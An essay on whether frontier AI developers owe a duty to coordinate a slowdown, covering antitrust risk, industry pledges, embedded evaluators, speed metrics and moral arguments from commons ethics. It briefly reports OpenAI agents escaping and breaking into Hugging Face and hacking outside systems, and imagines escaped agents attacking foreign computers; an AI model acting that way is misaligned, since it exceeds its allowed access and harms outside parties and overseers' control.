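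Only legislation could reliably stop private lawsuits. A draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would protect companies that exchange information or assistance to deal with a risk from a frontier model. It would more clearly protect a warning about a dangerous model than a promise to stop training. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, argue that a bill of this kind would stop antitrust law from deterring legitimate work on AI security. Felstead suggests amending the 1993 statute to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, through a transparent, time-limited and reviewable process. A law that required developers to pause would remove the antitrust problem, because developers wouldn't be conspiring by obeying it.

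Amodei asked in September for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, was suspicious of such requests. He said that when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together, "all of my alarm bells go off", because he thought the regulations would protect established companies from new competitors. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) notes that he was giving his personal opinion. The administration later called the companies' request for a broad exemption "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

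The suspicion has some basis. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts consulted opposed an exemption, though many wanted guidance. One mentioned a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. If a slowdown pleased every developer's shareholders, the reason might be that it let the companies spend less and charge more. The duty to coordinate is therefore a duty to seek an agreement that outsiders supervise and that new companies can join on equal terms. Such an agreement would also partly answer Karpf's objection to letting the industry police itself.

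Antitrust law gives a developer a good reason not to sign a private pausing contract now, but it doesn't justify doing nothing. The developer can still act alone, work with rivals on research and put a detailed plan to the authorities. Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that a senior American official said enforcers need to hear more about possible safety collaborations before deciding whether they are a problem.

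### What counts as trying

The steps a developer can take towards an agreement range from publishing a sentence on its website to accepting a delay that loses it sales. The judgements in the last column are based on how much the developer gives up by taking each step and whether the step is useful if no rival takes part.

| Step | Cost to the developer | Owed even if rivals refuse? |
|---|---|---|
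| State that it would slow down if others did | Very low | Yes |
| Propose terms | Low | Yes, and again when circumstances change |
| Make its own compliance checkable | Moderate | Yes |
| Move first | A delay it can absorb | Yes, for a limited time |
| Punish no one for joining | A lost chance to gain ground | Yes |

The least a developer can do is say that it would slow down if its rivals did. Collins argues in *Beyond Individualism* that when people could do more good together than separately, individuals have a duty to signal that they are willing to coordinate. Anthropic did so in a June 2026 essay, writing that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did so too. The word "expect" allows Anthropic to back out, and a firmer promise would have been only a little harder to make. Since the lawsuit, a cautious company might address its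 statement to the government and limit it to safety, without mentioning products or prices.

Proposing terms is harder than calling for an agreement because it shows whether a company means what it says. According to Anthropic's own essay, a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. A developer that sets out those terms gives its rivals something to accept or amend. If they refuse, it should keep the offer open, since an incident such as the escape of OpenAI's agents can change minds quickly.

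A developer has a duty to let outsiders check its compliance by seeing how it trains and tests its models, whatever its rivals do. Rivals can't trust a promise that nobody can check, and inspection protects the public even if no agreement follows. An independent auditor is better for this than a rival, because competitors that share release dates and product plans risk an antitrust case. The auditor need only report whether the developer has kept its commitments.

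The most debatable part is how much a developer must lose by moving first. The delays of 2026 suggest that a leading company can withstand a delay of several weeks, so it is reasonable to expect at least one from each of the leaders. Each should announce its delay in advance so that its rivals can respond. If no rival responds, the developer has no duty to keep making the same sacrifice for the sake of an agreement. It may still have to delay a dangerous model, but it would owe that to the public whether or not it had rivals. A struggling company might owe a shorter delay, or only a promise to follow the leaders.

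To avoid punishing anyone for joining a slowdown, a developer must not take advantage of a rival's caution. It shouldn't bring forward a release because a rival has paused, or tell the rival's customers that they chose the losing company. It also shouldn't punish its own employees for signing letters in favour of slowing down. A developer can't promise its rivals not to pursue their customers, because an agreement to divide a market is illegal *per se*. It has to choose on its own to hold back, and it can do so even if it has refused to slow down.

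## What have the developers done to coordinate?

AI developers have promised to cooperate on safety since at least 2017, when Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and many researchers endorsed the Asilomar AI Principles. *Can AI Remain Safe as Companies Race to Develop It?* (Conn, 2017) quotes the "Race Avoidance" principle, under which teams should "actively cooperate to avoid corner cutting on safety standards". Few people would disagree with that principle, but it doesn't specify what any particular company has to do.

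A rival can rely on a promise to slow down only if it is specific, binds a named company and can be checked by outsiders. The developers' main promises before 2026 were mostly about safety in general, and each was weak on at least one of these points.

### Pledges before 2026

| Pledge | What the companies promised | Who took it on | How outsiders could check | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
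| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | To stop competing with a careful project close to AGI and start helping it | OpenAI | They couldn't, because OpenAI judges which projects qualify | OpenAI still competes with every rival |
| Frontier Model Forum, 2023 | To work together on safety research and best practices | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and later other members | No public test of compliance | Members share information but set their own pace |
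| Seoul commitments, 2024 | To publish safety frameworks, and not to build or release a model whose risks they couldn't keep within limits | 16 companies | By reading the frameworks, though each company set its own limits | The leading developers published frameworks, some with clauses about rivals |

OpenAI's charter comes closest to a promise about the race itself, but that commitment would take effect only when a rival was near AGI, when OpenAI would lose most by keeping it. Anthropic presents itself as a safety company, and by November 2026 its best model was about level with OpenAI's, but OpenAI was still trying to beat it.

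At the Seoul summit, each company agreed to stop by itself if it had to, whatever its rivals did. Critics had called an earlier summit, at Bletchley Park in England, "worthy but toothless", according to Fortune (2024), and some of its participants wrote an open letter arguing for "enforceable regulatory mandates" instead of voluntary measures. Events have mostly supported them. Within two years of the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all added clauses to their frameworks that let a rival's conduct affect their own precautions. One lasting benefit of the commitments is that the frameworks are public, so outsiders could see when the companies weakened them.

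### Anthropic's call in June

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic's research institute published the essay *When AI Builds Itself*, in which the company wrote that it would expect to slow down if other leading developers verifiably did the same. *When AI Builds Itself* also warned that AI systems might be designing and training their own successors within two years. Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who leads the institute, told the BBC that the industry "has a gas pedal, but it doesn't have a brake pedal".

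Anthropic wanted the leading laboratories to create a way to slow down or pause together. It thought that a pause by one company would achieve much less, and that laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions. It cited the precedent of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. It conceded that AI would be harder to inspect, since a company can train a model out of sight in a private data centre.

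Anthropic's proposal bound nobody, and Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) describes its cool reception. OpenAI had argued two days earlier that elected governments, not any single company, should decide the pace of AI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the industry, objected that Anthropic's evidence showed faster programming under human supervision, which is very different from AI improving itself. Holger Mueller, a technology analyst, asked whether Anthropic wanted to freeze the market or to slow its competitors while it regrouped.

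The timing encouraged such suspicions. Anthropic had filed to sell shares three days before the essay came out, and it released Claude Fable 5 five days after. Fudan University treats the release as inconsistent with the call for a pause. That is a little unfair, because Anthropic had offered to slow down only if others did, and none had agreed. But a company gives up nothing by making an offer that no rival has accepted, so rivals can learn little from the offer about whether the company would keep its word.

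### The employees' letter

Employees of competing companies welcomed the idea more than their employers had. On 28 July, soon after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signers wrote that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk that AI will advance beyond anyone's ability to understand or control it. Society might therefore need "the option to buy time". But they said every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down, and the world lacked the tools to slow everyone at once. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools.

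The signers agreed that rivalry keeps any one company from slowing down alone, but they did not use this to excuse the pace. They reasoned that somebody should build the means for all the companies to slow down together. Nolan (2026) points out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask any company to change its speed at the time. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, told her that the signers he had talked to "don't want a pause" but want to have the option later.

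Support varied widely between companies. On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask counted 546 signers from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google and Google DeepMind. By LinkedIn's staff numbers, these were 9.8%, 3.3% and 1.9% of their workforces. Many senior people signed, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Anca Dragan, who leads safety and alignment at Google DeepMind. Mowshowitz found xAI conspicuously missing.

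Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that AI might one day advance so fast that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. OpenAI was offering to help with preparations on a timetable set by others.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought the signers were still playing down the danger. He argued that if engineers disagreed this much about whether a bridge would collapse, officials would close it at once. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was vague but defended it because it let people who disagree about the size of the risk sign the same letter. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern is widespread inside the companies, but weak evidence that they would accept any particular limit.

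Treasury secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause six weeks later, but the signers had asked only for the ability to pause.

### Each side asks the other to act

On 3 September five state legislators made a similar request of the companies themselves. *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) calls on all frontier laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately. The companies would negotiate it jointly, and third parties could verify it. The legislators, who sponsored the AI safety laws of New York, Illinois and California, expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond, but they did not see the framework as a replacement for government action.

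Bores and colleagues also gave a moral reason, writing that the laboratories have "the moral responsibility to take extraordinary action" on challenges they have themselves set in motion. On this view, each company has a duty to solve the problem it helped cause, even if its rivals are also to blame.

The legislators left the companies to decide what should trigger a slowdown, how long it should last and who should verify it. A contract between competitors to slow down carries a high antitrust risk, and state legislators couldn't protect the companies from it because they can't change federal law. Within six weeks, developers' employees had asked the federal government to build the means of slowing down, and legislators had asked the developers to do so.

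### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's essay of 12 September divided the work between companies and governments. He described pacing as taking enough time to align and safeguard models, with outsiders confirming it, rather than halting training. His plan had three steps, which he thought could happen in a different order.

| Step | Who has to act | What they would do | Did Anthropic commit itself? |
|---|---|---|---|
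| Embedded evaluators | Each company | Give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access | Yes, whatever its rivals did |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies, with government help | Agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress | No |
| Global coordination | Democratic and authoritarian governments | Negotiate agreements, as far as they can verify them | No |

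Anthropic promised to let people monitor how fast it develops AI, but didn't promise to slow down. This is less evasive than it sounds, because in an assurance game, a company that can prove what it is doing makes it safer for others to slow down. Evaluators also need to be in place before a limit takes effect.

Altman, Musk and Hassabis all responded favourably the same day, but only Altman made a specific commitment. ABC News reports that he called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. Two companies had now agreed to inspection, but none had committed to a particular pace of development.

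David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, challenged the companies to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He had accused Anthropic in June of seeking government intervention to protect its own position, so he had presumably already made up his mind. But it is a fair challenge to any company that blames the government for its own haste. Altman had said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for a law, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their work in August.

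Sacks's challenge is less fair when applied to a joint limit. Within a week of the essay, customers sued over what looked like a private agreement, and the administration later dismissed the companies' request for an exemption. An official can't reasonably tell companies to coordinate by themselves while refusing to remove the legal risk of doing so, unless he thinks separate action is enough.

### What evaluators could see

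Under Amodei's plan, evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison overstates the evaluators' power, because bank supervisors work for a government that can order a bank to change its practices. If an evaluator reported a problem, the company would decide what to do about it.

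From mid-August to late October, the outside evaluation group METR had unusual access to Anthropic, analysing its internal data and interviewing employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026). The finding is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive published an essay during the same weeks calling for a slower pace. But it doesn't prove bad faith, because most of the year in question came before the essay and Anthropic had not promised to stay below any speed.

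Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published findings. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

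If the aim is to slow the race, Anthropic has a good reason not to publish its research methods, since they would help its rivals go faster. But this means that OpenAI, for example, can't judge the evidence for itself and has to trust METR. That may be tolerable, since Chan and Huamani report that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its work, although companies give it access and free use of their models. Still, a group that needs a company's permission to do its job has some reason to stay on good terms with that company. Rivals could more easily trust evaluators who had a legal right to access.

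METR was measuring acceleration, which is also a different task from checking a promise. An evaluator who only has to decide whether a company stayed within an agreed limit could publish the answer while disclosing very little of the evidence behind it.

### The White House accord

On 29 September, the companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, their largest joint commitment of the year. The title uses "super intelligence" to mean AI because Trump prefers the term, as Hiscott and Hendrycks explain in *AISN #83* (2026). Amodei signed for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip designer Nvidia.

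The signatories agreed that companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of controls, according to the text that Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes and summarises:

1. Internal controls to monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, and to make sure that it doesn't hack into other systems.
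2. An internal team to make sure that these controls work and that the company fixes any faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to oversee the process and receive everyone's reports.

None of the four deals with the pace of development. A company could have excellent controls and still double its speed, or spend less time testing each model, as long as the tests it did run worked as intended. The only thing the accord commits the companies to do together is meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. They could use those meetings to discuss how long testing should take, but they haven't committed to it.

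The accord rests on the belief that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". A company that signed it has accepted responsibility for its own models, so it can't easily blame a competitor if it skips a safeguard. All the leading American developers signed, so it is also harder for any of them to complain that it would be taking these precautions alone. But the responsibility they accepted covers only their own technology, and not the effect of making a rival hurry, as Microsoft made Google hurry in 2023.

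Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A public promise has some moral force, because a company that breaks it is easier to blame than one that never made it. But the accord creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The signatories wrote only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law over time. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects that companies can still define how far their own oversight extends (Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

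His objection gained some force the same day, when The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An internal team like the one the accord describes helps only if executives listen to it. The outside auditor and the board committee might make its warnings harder to ignore, depending on how much each company lets them see.

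Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety, which is true of each company's own models. Amodei later wrote that the accord encouraged steps similar to his embedded evaluators. The accord does require an outside assessment, but an auditor who visits to test controls falls short of an evaluator who works inside the company.

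### A hotline with China

Governments have done less about the global step. During Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation. Amodei welcomed this in a footnote to his November essay.

ABC News reports that in September he had ranked by difficulty the agreements that might follow. The easiest would be a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. Testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, would be harder. Limiting how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still, though he thought it could work like the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each country its deterrent.

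A hotline ranks below all of these because it doesn't restrict what either country may build, but it could still prevent a disaster. If a swarm of American AI agents escaped from a test and attacked Chinese computers, the Chinese government might think the attack was deliberate unless someone in Washington could quickly explain. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in June 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests less than two months later. But they had already been negotiating about tests for years, whereas the United States and China have barely begun to talk about the pace of AI.

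### Anthropic's promises of 30 November

On 30 November, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. The law would also set speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and would control the pace of frontier development as a whole. He said Anthropic would start following these principles voluntarily and had been working with embedded evaluators since September.

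For the first time, Anthropic made promises about its own speed that didn't depend on a rival's actions or a dangerous test result. It put off its next large training run by at least six weeks and adopted the 14-day wait between training a frontier model and using it to help build better ones.

The waiting period is easier to verify than most promises in this field. An evaluator inside the company needs to know when training ended and when researchers first used the model to develop its successor. But Anthropic would have to define both events carefully. Developers train a model in several stages, so a company in a hurry could declare training finished early and keep adjusting the model during the wait. It could also argue that a slightly improved model doesn't advance the frontier.

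Nothing yet prevents Anthropic from dropping the rule. Amodei calls these actions "first steps" that the company hopes "to formalize over time". But in February, its board unanimously gave up a formal promise. OpenAI has not announced a matching delay, and Altman and Brockman gave no figures for the limits they called for in their own essay that day.

### Agreeing on a speedometer

OpenAI and Anthropic have made more progress on measuring the pace of AI development than on limiting it. According to Euronews' *Who decides when AI should slow down?* (2026), by early December they were sharing data on how fast their models were improving, but they disagreed about how to measure the rate of improvement and when to slow down.

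*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) covers metrics that Anthropic proposed in September. Using ratings from its own models, the company estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI counts finished tasks instead. It estimated that in October its agents completed unaided 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

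Anthropic's figure grew more than 26-fold in six months and OpenAI's doubled in seven months, but the two growth rates aren't comparable. One company estimated who leads the work, and the other estimated how often an agent succeeds at a job of a certain length. A joint speed limit needs a common unit, because otherwise each company could choose the measure that made it look slow.

Sharing the data also carries a risk. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model of an AI race, teams may take less care once they know how close the race is, and OpenAI and Anthropic are very close. If they exchange progress figures before agreeing on a limit, each will know better how little extra speed it needs to get ahead.

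## Does calling for regulation discharge a developer's share?

A developer that has called for regulation can argue that doing so discharged its duty. On this view, it can't slow the race by itself, it has asked lawmakers to slow everyone, and the rest is up to them. Philosophers have debated a similar defence of people who campaign for climate laws but keep driving.

The defence is partly right, because a developer can meet its duty to work towards an agreement by campaigning seriously for a law. But campaigning can't replace the restraint that a developer can sustain on its own, and some developers have lobbied against the kind of rules they say they want.

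### The herder's defence

The best support for the defence comes from *Ethical Obligations in a Tragedy of the Commons* (Johnson, 2003), which takes up Garrett Hardin's parable of herders who share a field that can't feed all their animals. Each herder keeps the whole benefit of an extra animal but shares the damage to the field with everyone. With 100 animals on the field, a herder who adds one gains 1 and loses about 1/100. If she removes one instead, she loses 1 and gains about 1/100, and another herder may also use the grass she saves.

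Johnson argues that a herder on a shared field has a duty to work for a collective agreement, which in practice usually means a law or a treaty, and to keep to it once it exists. Many people believe she should also cut her herd, even if others don't, to a size the field could bear if everyone did the same. Johnson disagrees because no single herd harms the field, so the only reason to cut is to prevent the field's collapse, and nobody can reasonably expect one herder's cut to do that.

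Johnson thinks organising is more promising than restraint, even though others can leave the work to the herder who does it. A greedy neighbour's animals can eat the grass that a careful herder saves, but the neighbour can't take over the benefit of her campaign in the same way. Organisers can also explain the danger and propose rules, whereas someone who only shrinks her herd communicates very little. Johnson calls organising an imperfect duty, Kant's term for a duty with no exact measure of how much time and effort it requires.

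If training runs are like animals grazing on a commons, a developer should campaign for a law but need not slow down until it passes. Kahn, in *The Tragedy of the Commons as an Essentially Aggregative Harm*, agrees with Johnson that people should seek a collective solution, but adds that doing so is a reasonable precaution as well as a service to the common good, because they would otherwise contribute to a harm. A developer therefore can't treat its campaign as charity.

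### Is a developer like a herder?

Johnson excludes any user large enough to damage the commons alone. Frontier developers are that large in at least one respect, because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a rival's help. Johnson contrasts the herder with a murderer, who must refrain whatever other murderers do because each murder has its own victim. Keeping one's own models under control is more like refraining from murder than like cutting a herd, so campaigning for regulation cannot replace it.

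The pace of the race is more like the field, since it depends on several companies. But five developers have much less incentive against restraint than a thousand herders do. Suppose the members of each group share equally in the benefit when one of them holds back. A herder who holds back gains overall only if the total benefit is more than a thousand times what he loses, while for a developer it only has to be more than five times.

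Another of Johnson's cases is more awkward for the developers. People throw pebbles onto a pile that is slowly crushing an innocent person. No single pebble does harm, and no individual thrower can save the victim by holding back, so his argument seems to permit throwing. He replies that we already have a collective agreement not to contribute to an innocent person's death, whereas herders have no agreement about a field that has only recently become crowded. He would make some allowance for people who threw to escape serious harm, but not for people who threw for a reward.

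AI developers resemble the pebble-throwers in this respect, because the harm they warn about is people's deaths. They also have their own agreement, the Seoul commitments of 2024. Johnson regards failing to live up to a working agreement as a paradigm of unethical behaviour. A developer could reply that the Seoul agreement never worked, since each company set its own limits. That criticism is fair, but it is a weak excuse for a company that failed to keep to the limits it had set.

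Campaigning for regulation is also less secure than Johnson suggests. A rival can't use up the benefits of a developer's lobbying, but it can cancel them by lobbying the same legislators against regulation.

### Fair shares

The political philosopher Liam Murphy offers a different defence, based on fairness. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), he objects that utilitarianism makes unfair demands on people who comply with it when others don't. He thinks a duty to help others should never require more of people than their fair share, which is what they would have to do if everyone contributed.

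In *Fairness and Fair Shares*, Horton (2011) imagines two passers-by, Jane and John, who see two children drowning. Each could save one child with little sacrifice, but John refuses. Murphy concludes that Jane has no duty to save the second child, which Horton finds highly counter-intuitive. Horton agrees that asking Jane to do more than her share is unfair, but he thinks this objection grows stronger as the extra sacrifice increases. When the sacrifice is small and a life is at stake, the unfairness doesn't excuse her from saving the second child.

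By Horton's standard, a rival's haste may excuse a developer from pausing alone for a year, but not from another week of testing. Murphy's own limit also gives developers less of an excuse than it first appears to, for two reasons.

It applies to duties to help. Jane didn't put the children in the water, but the developers are helping to create the danger. If Jane had pushed one of the children in, few people would care whether John had done his share.

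A developer's fair share also includes more than asking for a law. If every developer did its part, each would slow down. Murphy's limit means that a developer doesn't have to do more than that, but it doesn't excuse doing less. The developer might answer that it owes only the sacrifice it would make if everyone slowed down, and that slowing down costs more when rivals carry on. Suppose a joint delay of six weeks would cost it $100 million, while the same delay alone would cost $400 million because customers would leave. If the cost rises evenly with time, the developer would still owe a delay of about a week and a half, which would cost it the same $100 million.

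### Doing what one urges on others

Marion Hourdequin replied to Johnson in 2010 that people who campaign for a climate agreement should also cut their own emissions. *Climate Change, Moral Integrity, and Obligations to Reduce Individual Greenhouse Gas Emissions* (Hedberg 2018) defends Hourdequin's argument that integrity "recommends congruence between one's actions and positions at the personal and political level". Hedberg compares a campaigner who does not cut their own emissions to a plantation owner who advocates abolition while keeping slaves.

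Integrity doesn't require perfection. Hedberg thinks Al Gore may fly around the country to warn people about climate change, because the flights serve the campaign, but a joyride would need another justification. Anthropic defends staying near the frontier in a similar way, arguing that it must train powerful models in order to study them and to influence its rivals. That argument could justify a model trained mainly for safety research, but it is a weaker justification for a new shopping feature.

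Hedberg also proposes that people of integrity keep trying to do a little more than they do now, within the limits of their other commitments. For a developer, this could mean lengthening a voluntary waiting period each time it finds it can bear the current one.

Johnson later accepted that people should make limited cuts to support their main duty to organise, though not that they must cut to a level that would be sustainable if everyone adopted it. He had already allowed in 2003 that campaigners might need to cut their own use to convince others that they were sincere. Hourdequin (2011), in *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility*, thinks such cuts can do more than he allows, because they communicate a willingness to cooperate, and a collective-action problem is much easier to solve when people trust others to reciprocate.

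By the end of this exchange, the two philosophers differed mainly about how much one person's restraint achieves. Johnson's position is stronger in the case of a commuter, because hardly anyone notices when she stops driving. But OpenAI and Anthropic watch each other closely. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a developer that credibly commits to going slower leads its rivals to slow down too. Restraint by a leading developer can therefore be part of the campaign for an agreement, as well as a sign of good faith.

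### Five tests for a call that counts

Johnson argues for campaigning as a way to bring about an agreement, and Hourdequin's argument gives others a reason to believe the campaigner. A call for regulation would have to pass five tests to serve both purposes.

1. It is specific enough for a legislator to draft a law from it. Everyone can support "sensible rules", so a company that supports them has committed itself to nothing.
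2. It costs the caller something, such as money, sales or political friends.
3. The company's lobbyists ask for the same thing as its chief executive.
4. The company behaves in the meantime roughly as it wants the law to make everyone behave, as far as it can afford to.
5. The company keeps up its support when a bill is close to passing, which is when support matters most.

The second test matters because insincere companies can also make statements that require no sacrifice. Suppose A thinks there is a 40% chance that B would slow down if others did. If B would call for regulation either way, A learns nothing from the call. But suppose there is an 80% chance that B would make a commitment requiring real sacrifice if it were willing to slow down, and a 20% chance if it weren't. After seeing the commitment, A should raise its estimate to (0.4 × 0.8)/(0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2), or about 73%. That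 is enough for A to slow down too in the assurance game with a 50% threshold.

A company can fail one test for good reasons. For example, it may oppose a bill because the bill is badly written. But it should then be able to say what it would accept instead, and support that when somebody proposes it.

### Positions on actual laws

State legislators have given developers several chances to support binding rules since 2024. The two leading companies responded differently.

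| Measure | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Asked for changes, then gave cautious approval | Opposed it |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Supported it | Opposed it, then asked for a stronger version in August 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Supported it, after early reservations | Welcomed it once the governor had signed |
| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Supported it | Prefers its yearly audits to the Massachusetts plan |
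| Massachusetts audit proposal, still pending | Supports it | Wants less frequent audits |
| Federal pre-emption of state laws, 2025 | Opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws | Asked for relief from state laws |

The first serious test was SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to adopt safety plans and exposed them to lawsuits if they caused a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Elon Musk supported it shortly before the final vote, although it would have applied to xAI. Anthropic's support was half-hearted. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei recalls having mixed feelings because a law written before the risks were clear might impose useless requirements and miss the real dangers. He had seen this happen with Anthropic's own safety policy, where he thinks 95% of the effort can go to fixed requirements that matter very little.

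That is a reasonable worry, but almost any company can say that a bill has come too early. Anthropic's later conduct makes the explanation more believable. It supported SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, which Amodei describes as transparency laws. In June 2026 it went much further, proposing that outside testers check every model above a computing power threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under the proposal, the government could block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Anthropic also promised substantial financial backing for the proposal.

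The June proposal was specific, but little of it concerned pace. Amodei wrote then that more aggressive measures might become necessary "perhaps relatively soon", but that he didn't want to get ahead of himself. Less than six months later, he asked for legal limits on speed. Anthropic therefore has passed the first test since June on safety testing, but only since November on the race itself.

OpenAI has shifted further toward regulation, having started with less support for it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI wanted California to toughen a law it had opposed. This is weaker evidence of conviction than early support would have been, because OpenAI resisted the law until the danger had become public and embarrassing. Still, a company may learn from an accident, and it would be perverse to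 condemn OpenAI for changing its mind.

### The audit bill in Massachusetts

OpenAI and Anthropic now disagree about a Massachusetts bill that could pass within a month. In July the state Senate approved a provision that would require independent evaluators to assess the catastrophic risks of leading developers' models every 120 days. According to 中财网's *马州AI严审令OpenAI不满 Anthropic大力支持* (2026), the provision covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and would make the results public. Evaluators would look for risks of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. Fines could reach $3 million, but the state couldn't use a bad result to stop development.

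Anthropic supports the plan, arguing that the industry shouldn't assess its own safety. OpenAI warns that such frequent reviews would delay cybersecurity models that could help defenders, and wants states to follow Illinois, which requires an annual audit. Both companies are lobbying legislators. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* places Google with OpenAI. Ryan (2026), in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*, calls the proposed safeguards the strictest of any state's.

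OpenAI has a point about uniform rules, because a company that must satisfy 50 sets of state rules will spend money on paperwork that it could spend on safety. Its objection to how often audits would happen is less convincing. GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so a yearly audit could miss several models, and even one every 120 days could miss some. It is also unclear why the audits would delay a release for long if the state can't stop development over a bad result.

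The Illinois audits mainly check whether a developer follows its own safety policy, while the Massachusetts evaluators would judge the danger itself. A developer with a weak policy could pass the Illinois audit every year.

Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, explains that the Senate put the provision into an economic development bill, which the House had passed by 148 votes to 2 without any rules for frontier AI. Negotiators from both chambers have been working on a compromise since 30 July and were still in talks on 3 December. The bill will lapse if they don't finish by 5 January. Anthropic can press the House negotiators now to show that it keeps up its support when a law is near. OpenAI could propose a compromise, such as an audit for each major release, instead of only arguing for fewer audits.

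### Saying one thing and funding another

The New York legislator Alex Bores, referring to OpenAI's lobbying against such audits, accused technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. According to Axios, OpenAI responded that it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a formal policy on reporting serious incidents to the public. OpenAI's Dean Ball said, "My preferred policy is to have one," but admitted that the company still had no such policy.

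A reporting policy would be useful, but it doesn't answer Bores's charge that OpenAI resists rules it couldn't change by itself, because OpenAI could change that policy by itself. A better answer is that OpenAI has endorsed a plan to require outside safety reviews of AI companies' technology, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If OpenAI supports that plan through to a vote, Bores's charge will apply mainly to its lobbying in the states.

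Bores has a stake in this dispute. He sponsored the RAISE Act, and a political committee called Leading the Future has campaigned against his run for Congress. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped launch the committee in August 2025 with more than $100 million behind it. The committee supports candidates who want light regulation and a single national standard. Brockman gave as an individual, so his donations don't prove OpenAI's position. But he also signed the White House accord for the company, and legislators can hardly ignore its president's political spending.

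Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which backs candidates who favour stronger safeguards. That is a lot of money in state politics, but only about 0.002% of the $895 billion Anthropic has committed to spend on computing power. The donation probably hurt Anthropic more politically than financially, because the company took a side against people close to the administration.

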